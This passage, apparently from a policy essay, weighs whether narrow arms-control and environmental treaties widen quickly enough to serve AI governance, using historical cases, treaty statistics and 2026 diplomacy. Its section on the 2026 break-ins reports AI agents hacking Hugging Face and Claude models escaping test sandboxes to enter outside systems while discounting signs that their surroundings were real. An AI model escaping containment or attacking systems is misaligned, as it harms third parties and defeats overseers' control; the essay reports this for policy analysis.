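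The science helps explain how the 1996 treaty got a good monitoring system, but the end of the Cold War better explains its timing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations began. If governments had wanted a complete ban in 1980, they could probably have had one with somewhat less reliable monitoring.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't come into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. As of October 2025, nine of them had either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States and China had signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

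The Arms Control Association nevertheless credits the treaty with creating a strong norm against testing. Between its opening for signature and October 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted tests, for a total of ten. At first, the treaty required little change from the United States and Russia, because both had already stopped testing. It probably had more effect on France and China, which were still testing in 1996 and stopped that year. Some of the competition has since moved to computer simulations of nuclear explosions, which the treaty allows.

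### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships at enormous expense. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that agreement became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the three countries, with France and Italy, stopped nearly all battleship construction for ten years and limited the total tonnage of each fleet, allowing Japan three-fifths as much as Britain or the United States.

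The treaty also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it set no limit on how many a country could build. Most British cruisers built during the war had displaced 4,000 to 5,000 tons. The new limit was so generous that navies competed to build the most powerful cruisers it allowed.

By the end of 1929, Britain and Australia had built or started 15 of these heavy cruisers, Japan 12 and the United States eight, all begun after they signed the treaty. Navies would have built some new cruisers anyway, and Japan's first designs were under way before 1922. But the sudden jump in size and firepower suggests that the limit on battleships, and the generous one on cruisers, affected what they built.

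Only part of the competition moved to cruisers. On paper, 35 cruisers of 10,000 tons weigh as much as ten battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted, and the United States alone gave up more than ten large warships it was building. The treaty therefore probably reduced the overall race, even though it intensified competition in cruisers.

Talks on cruisers failed in Geneva in 1927. Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes, while the United States preferred fewer, larger ones. In London in 1930, the three main naval powers agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept those limits.

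The London treaty widened the regime to cover the ships that had undermined it, as Haas's theory of spillover would predict. But the three countries gave up little. Britain could have 15 heavy cruisers and Japan 12, the number each had already built or started, and the United States could have 18, ten more than it had. Competition then moved to cruisers with smaller guns. Japan designed one class with fifteen six-inch guns and replaced these with eight-inch guns after the limits expired.

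Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. Finke notes that several parties had by then broken it in spirit or outright. The limits had lasted 14 years and widened once, but they ended because Japan no longer wanted a smaller fleet than its rivals.

### Launchers and warheads

The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Downs and colleagues judged shallow, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

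The United States had 1,710 launchers: 1,054 on land and 656 in submarines. In the late 1960s each of its missiles could attack only one target. By the late 1970s it had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, and each warhead could hit a separate target. The same launchers could now attack about 7,300 targets:

| American missiles, late 1970s | Launchers | Targets per missile | Targets |
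|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Other land-based missiles | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Poseidon submarine missiles | 496 | about 10 | about 4,960 |
| Polaris submarine missiles | 160 | 1 | 160 |

The average number of targets each missile could hit rose from one to more than four without any more launchers. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own missiles with several warheads in the mid-1970s. The largest, known in the West as the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, and the Soviets eventually had 308 of these missiles.

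This competition began before the freeze. The first American missiles with several independently aimed warheads entered service in 1970, and the two governments discussed banning them that year. The Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets would not accept, and a ban on flight tests, which would have preserved the American lead because only the United States had tested such missiles. The Soviets offered to ban production but allow flight tests, which would have let them catch up. Overcoming missile defences had been one of the main reasons for adding warheads, but both sides kept adding them after a separate treaty limited those defences in 1972.

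The Soviet Union and the United States addressed the problem again in a second agreement, signed in 1979. It limited each country to 1,200 launchers for missiles with several warheads and capped the number of warheads each type of missile could carry. The United States never ratified it, though both governments mostly observed it for several years.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 was the first treaty to require large cuts in long-range warheads, and it came 19 years after the launcher freeze. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules and let inspectors check how many a missile carried. A second START treaty would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never came into force.

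The earlier agreements gave negotiators definitions, experience and a forum for complaints, which made START easier to write. But the Soviet Union accepted much more intrusive inspections only when its rivalry with the United States was ending. In talks on both missiles and nuclear tests, governments first restricted what they could observe from outside, and competition continued where observation was harder. Cruisers, by contrast, were fairly easy for foreign navies to count, but governments left their numbers unlimited because they disagreed over how many each country needed.

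### How typical are the famous cases?

The famous cases are a poor sample of treaties in general, and the best available counts come from environmental law. *What We Know (and Could Know) About International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, Andonova and colleagues, 2020) describes a database that the political scientist Ronald Mitchell started in 2002, which covers more than 3,000 environmental agreements.

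Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, used the database to study 371 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. By the end of 2015, 141 (38%) had gained at least one protocol or amendment, and 230 (62%) had gained neither. Eighty-five had gained a protocol, and 75 had an amendment to the main treaty.

The 38% probably overstates how often treaties in general widen. Laurens and colleagues chose environmental law partly because protocols and amendments are more common there than elsewhere. Their count also includes changes that deepen a treaty or adjust its procedures without adding a subject. But some of the treaties were only a few years old in 2015 and may have widened since.

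The count also misses growth through separate treaties. The 1963 test ban has never gained a protocol or amendment, although the treaties of 1974 and 1996 extended its restrictions. IEADB's *Definitions* explains that the database groups legally related agreements into "lineages", such as the one that runs from a 1954 agreement on oil pollution at sea to the broader convention that replaced it in 1973. Counting the lineages that took on new subjects would measure widening more directly than counting amendments.

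Some treaties seem more likely to grow than others. Laurens and colleagues found that treaties changed more often if they had regular meetings of the parties or explicit amendment procedures. They also found more changes where many new states had joined or many original signatories had failed to ratify. They suggest that in both of these cases the parties learn something new about what other governments want, as they did when China and India initially refused to join the ozone protocol.

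*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examined 647 environmental treaties and found that each additional type of trade restriction was associated with about 23% more amendments in its basic estimate. The link appeared only in treaties that explicitly allowed amendments. Restrictions may create companies that profit from stricter rules, as happened with substitutes for CFCs. But governments that care more about a problem may both restrict trade and amend the treaty, so the restrictions may not be the cause.

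The same study looked at a random sample of 183 amendments. About 90% clearly or probably strengthened environmental protection or the institutions responsible for it, and only 2% weakened protection.

Only five of the 647 treaties were about weapons, and they were "particularly static". The estimates suggest that none had been amended by 2015. But five treaties are too few to show much. Even if 45% of all weapons treaties were eventually amended, a random sample of five would include no amended treaties about one time in 20. There seems to be no comparable count for arms control as a whole, so the evidence on how often military agreements widen comes mainly from famous cases.

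A treaty can also grow without achieving its aims. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and his colleagues published a review of 224 studies of treaties' effects, with a statistical analysis of the 82 that reported results in enough detail. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature they found that might make other treaties more effective. *Most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary from Hoffman's Global Strategy Lab, adds that mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness. It advises caution about new treaties outside trade and finance, and says those without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

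These findings support the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper cooperation usually needs enforcement, but they are less informative about agreements between rival powers. Hoffman told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work*, that his team analysed about 50 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. Many treaty studies compare countries that joined with countries that didn't, which can miss a treaty's effect on outsiders. For example, a norm against nuclear tests also restrains countries that never ratified the ban.

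An arms agreement may also be enforced in ways its text doesn't mention. If one superpower had resumed atmospheric tests after 1963, the other could have done the same within months. Both governments could foresee this, and the treaty held without inspectors or formal penalties. Retaliation works only if the other side can detect cheating, so transparency may have a larger effect in an arms agreement than the average across all treaties suggests.

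## Whether a narrow start leaves enough time for AI

When governments did extend an agreement to new subjects, they took between three and fifty years to do it. AI companies release markedly better models every few months, so a wait that was tolerable in regulating cruisers may be far too long for AI.

### How fast treaties widen and how fast AI improves

The waits below run from the signing or adoption of the first agreement to that of its main extension.

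| First agreement | Main extension | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | Many more chemicals, 1990 | 3 |
| Inspections of small reactors, 1961 | All peaceful nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons, 1968 | 7 |
| Battleships, 1922 | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines, 1930 | 8 |
| Certain conventional weapons, 1980 | Blinding lasers, 1995 | 15 |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Large cuts in warheads, 1991 | 19 |
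| Biological weapons, 1972 | Chemical weapons, 1993 | 21 |
| Nuclear tests except underground, 1963 | All nuclear tests, 1996 | 33 |
| Hotline for nuclear crises, 1963 | Cyber incidents, 2013 | 50 |

The median wait is 17 years. If the Kigali amendment of 2016 is counted as the main extension of the ozone treaty, that treaty's wait becomes 29 years and the median becomes 20. Widening usually takes longer than these figures, because they leave out the time governments took to ratify and the agreements that never widened.

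Two tests give an idea of how fast AI is improving. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and thirteen months later Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. At launch, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

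Neither test measures danger. A model could complete more freelance projects without getting any better at designing pathogens or evading its developers. Percentages can also exaggerate the pace, since a modest improvement may let a model solve many tasks of similar difficulty at once. Scores also depend on the software around a model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The scores are better evidence that AI has become much more capable at long and unfamiliar tasks, which an agent would also need to do to carry out a cyberattack by itself. They also suggest that an ability negotiators describe as a distant danger could become routine before parliaments ratify the treaty.

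### The argument that widening would come too late

Someone who expects AI to become uncontrollable within a few years can accept that narrow agreements often widen and still reject a narrow start, because the wider agreement may come too late. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public, whereas the ozone layer can recover even if a treaty is delayed.

The earlier example shows how much the delay could matter. In it, the narrow treaty is worth 20 units and is 40% likely, while the wide one is worth 500 and is 5% likely now. Suppose there is also a 20% chance each year that the danger the wide treaty addresses arrives, after which that treaty is worthless. The last two columns show how likely the wide treaty would have to be later to justify starting with the narrow one.

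| Wait for the later wide treaty | Chance that it comes in time | Chance needed if a wide treaty tried now would take effect at once | Chance needed if it would take three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 51% | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| 8 years | 17% | 20% | 5.7% |
| 17 years | 2% | Impossible | 43% |

With an eight-year wait, a narrow start compares poorly with an immediate wide treaty. But if the wide treaty would also take three years, the later attempt needs only a slightly better chance of success than today's 5%. Three years is optimistic, given that the Council of Europe began studying an AI convention in 2019 and still doesn't have one in force. Starting wide is slow too, which weakens the objection that narrow agreements have been slow to widen. With a 17-year wait, though, a narrow start is hard to justify under either assumption.

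### What a crisis can speed up

Governments can agree on treaties quickly when they are frightened. They agreed on the partial test ban of 1963 within ten days of opening talks in Moscow, and they agreed on two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl.

But the test ban followed five years of negotiation and left out the disputed underground tests, and the accident treaties left out the safety of the power plants. A crisis seems to speed up agreement on measures that governments have already worked out or that require little of them.

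If so, preparation is valuable. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need it. The best historical support probably comes from the IAEA. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light, the agency's trained inspectors could tighten some checks without new permission, but governments took six years to agree on wider access. Having inspectors already in place saves the years it takes to train them, but it doesn't help governments decide any faster what inspectors may see.

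### Leicht's case for being ready

Leicht, who wrote before the incidents of 2026, thinks most work on AI treaties is based on the mistaken assumption that the right design would satisfy every government. He thinks meaningful agreements are nearly impossible before a crisis, for three reasons.

The first is that the governments that matter have little to gain. The United States could regulate its own companies through its own institutions and needs little from other countries on AI. It would be suspicious of any Chinese proposal, and smaller countries wouldn't want to risk their access to American chips by supporting one. Verification would also expose secrets that the United States and China increasingly guard.

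Governments also disagree about how important AI is. When the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, Leicht expected those outside the top tier to bargain hard over their place. Few did, which he takes as evidence that their diplomats didn't understand what was at stake.

The third reason matters most for whether a narrow agreement can widen. Negotiations take years, and governments may change their minds in that time about what AI is for and what is dangerous about it. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation. Once AI became politically prominent, ministers and heads of government took over, gave little weight to the compromises their officials had reached, and nearly let the act fail. Similarly, officials working on a narrow AI agreement might spend three years building trust over incident reports, and new leaders might then reopen everything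 because they were concerned about jobs.

Leicht expects agreements to follow events that suddenly align governments' interests, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen or an arms race that those leading it can no longer afford. He thinks advocates can't create these openings but can prepare for them. He would brief governments that might mediate or contribute, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, so that they understand AI before a crisis. He would also write short proposals in the language of the relevant ministries, divided into parts that leaders could adopt separately at a late-night crisis meeting.

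On this account, advocates have less say over what a treaty covers first than most people who argue from severity or shared interest assume. A crisis over cyberattacks would produce an agreement on cyberattacks even if pathogens were more dangerous, and some dangers might never get a treaty.

Leicht's main modern example is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which was narrow and won support from China and Russia as well as the West. It fits his argument only loosely. Negotiators needed about 20 months to turn an interim deal into the final one, and Leicht acknowledges that the agreement was preventive. The United States left it in 2018. He also seems too sure that opportunities for agreement come from outside events. Governments banned blinding lasers and adopted the Kigali amendment without a disaster to prompt them. But neither agreement required a great power to give up something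 it thought decisive, which is the harder case for AI.

### Whether the break-ins of 2026 were an opening

In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems, and Meta reported an incident of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

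Governments took notice. The Indian Express reported that on 1 September China's cyberspace regulator called for vigilance over advanced models that bypass sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them. Later that month Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents as a topic for talks between the US and China. As recently as May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had told the Los Angeles Times that US policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on governing AI.

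The break-ins don't explain all of the progress, because officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May. Their clearest effect was inside the United States, where six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the accord's wording on unintended hacking with the companies' disclosures. The accord provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

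The US and Chinese governments both rejected slowing AI down. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'* reported that Trump told the UN General Assembly the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, just after the leaders of more than 20 other countries had urged binding safety measures. After his summit with Xi that week, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety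 channel*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of the summit's results, has one item on AI, which contains no limit on development.

The Chinese refusal leaves more room for agreement than the American one. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, reads Guo's remark as a response to Amodei's wish to preserve the American lead, rather than a position on any particular method of slowing down. In December Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese government advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. This is an adviser's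 opinion, not policy, but it suggests that a wider agreement on restricting such systems might be possible.

Trump's position may also have softened a little. After he met Xi in November, Fox News reported that he said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He was still denouncing global regulation that week, so he may have meant national rules.

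Some supporters of slowing down hope that a larger American lead would make Washington more willing to do so. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and got no clear answer. In September, Trump put the lead at a year or more, and Amodei has put it at six to twelve months. Qian argues that no lead may ever feel large enough, because Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is catching up. If that is right, export controls that widen the gap won't make a limit more likely.

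OpenAI and Anthropic have done more than either government. OpenAI says it briefly suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model until at least January, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. These are real sacrifices, but the companies can resume whenever they like, and no Chinese company has said it will pause too.

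So far, the break-ins seem to have made governments more willing to discuss incidents but hardly more willing to limit development. This is consistent with Leicht's view, since no incident did enough harm to change either government's interests. Even the discussion is behind schedule. On 10 November Bessent expected the US and China to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel at their next dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In December The Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear.

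### What to look for by the end of 2028

No treaty in the table widened within two years, so an agreement that hadn't widened by the end of 2028 wouldn't be unusual. That delay would still support the objection that narrow agreements usually widen too slowly for AI.

| | Evidence that a narrow start can widen in time | Evidence that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments have defined an incident and reported at least one real case | The channel isn't working, or a government has concealed a case it had agreed to report |
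| New subjects | They have added a duty that costs them something, such as notice of large training runs | They have added only declarations, while the dangerous abilities they discussed have spread |
| Companies | Both countries' laws require developers to report serious incidents | Reporting is still voluntary in either country |
| Next serious incident | An agreement follows within months and uses the existing channel | The governments blame each other, or start again with a new body |

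Leicht's argument would gain support if an agreement came soon after a crisis and covered little beyond the danger that caused it. A demanding agreement reached in a quiet year would count against his argument, as would a severe crisis that led to no agreement. The second outcome would be an even bigger problem for anyone relying on a crisis to speed things up. The test for Qian's argument is whether Washington accepts any limit on its own companies if the American lead grows.
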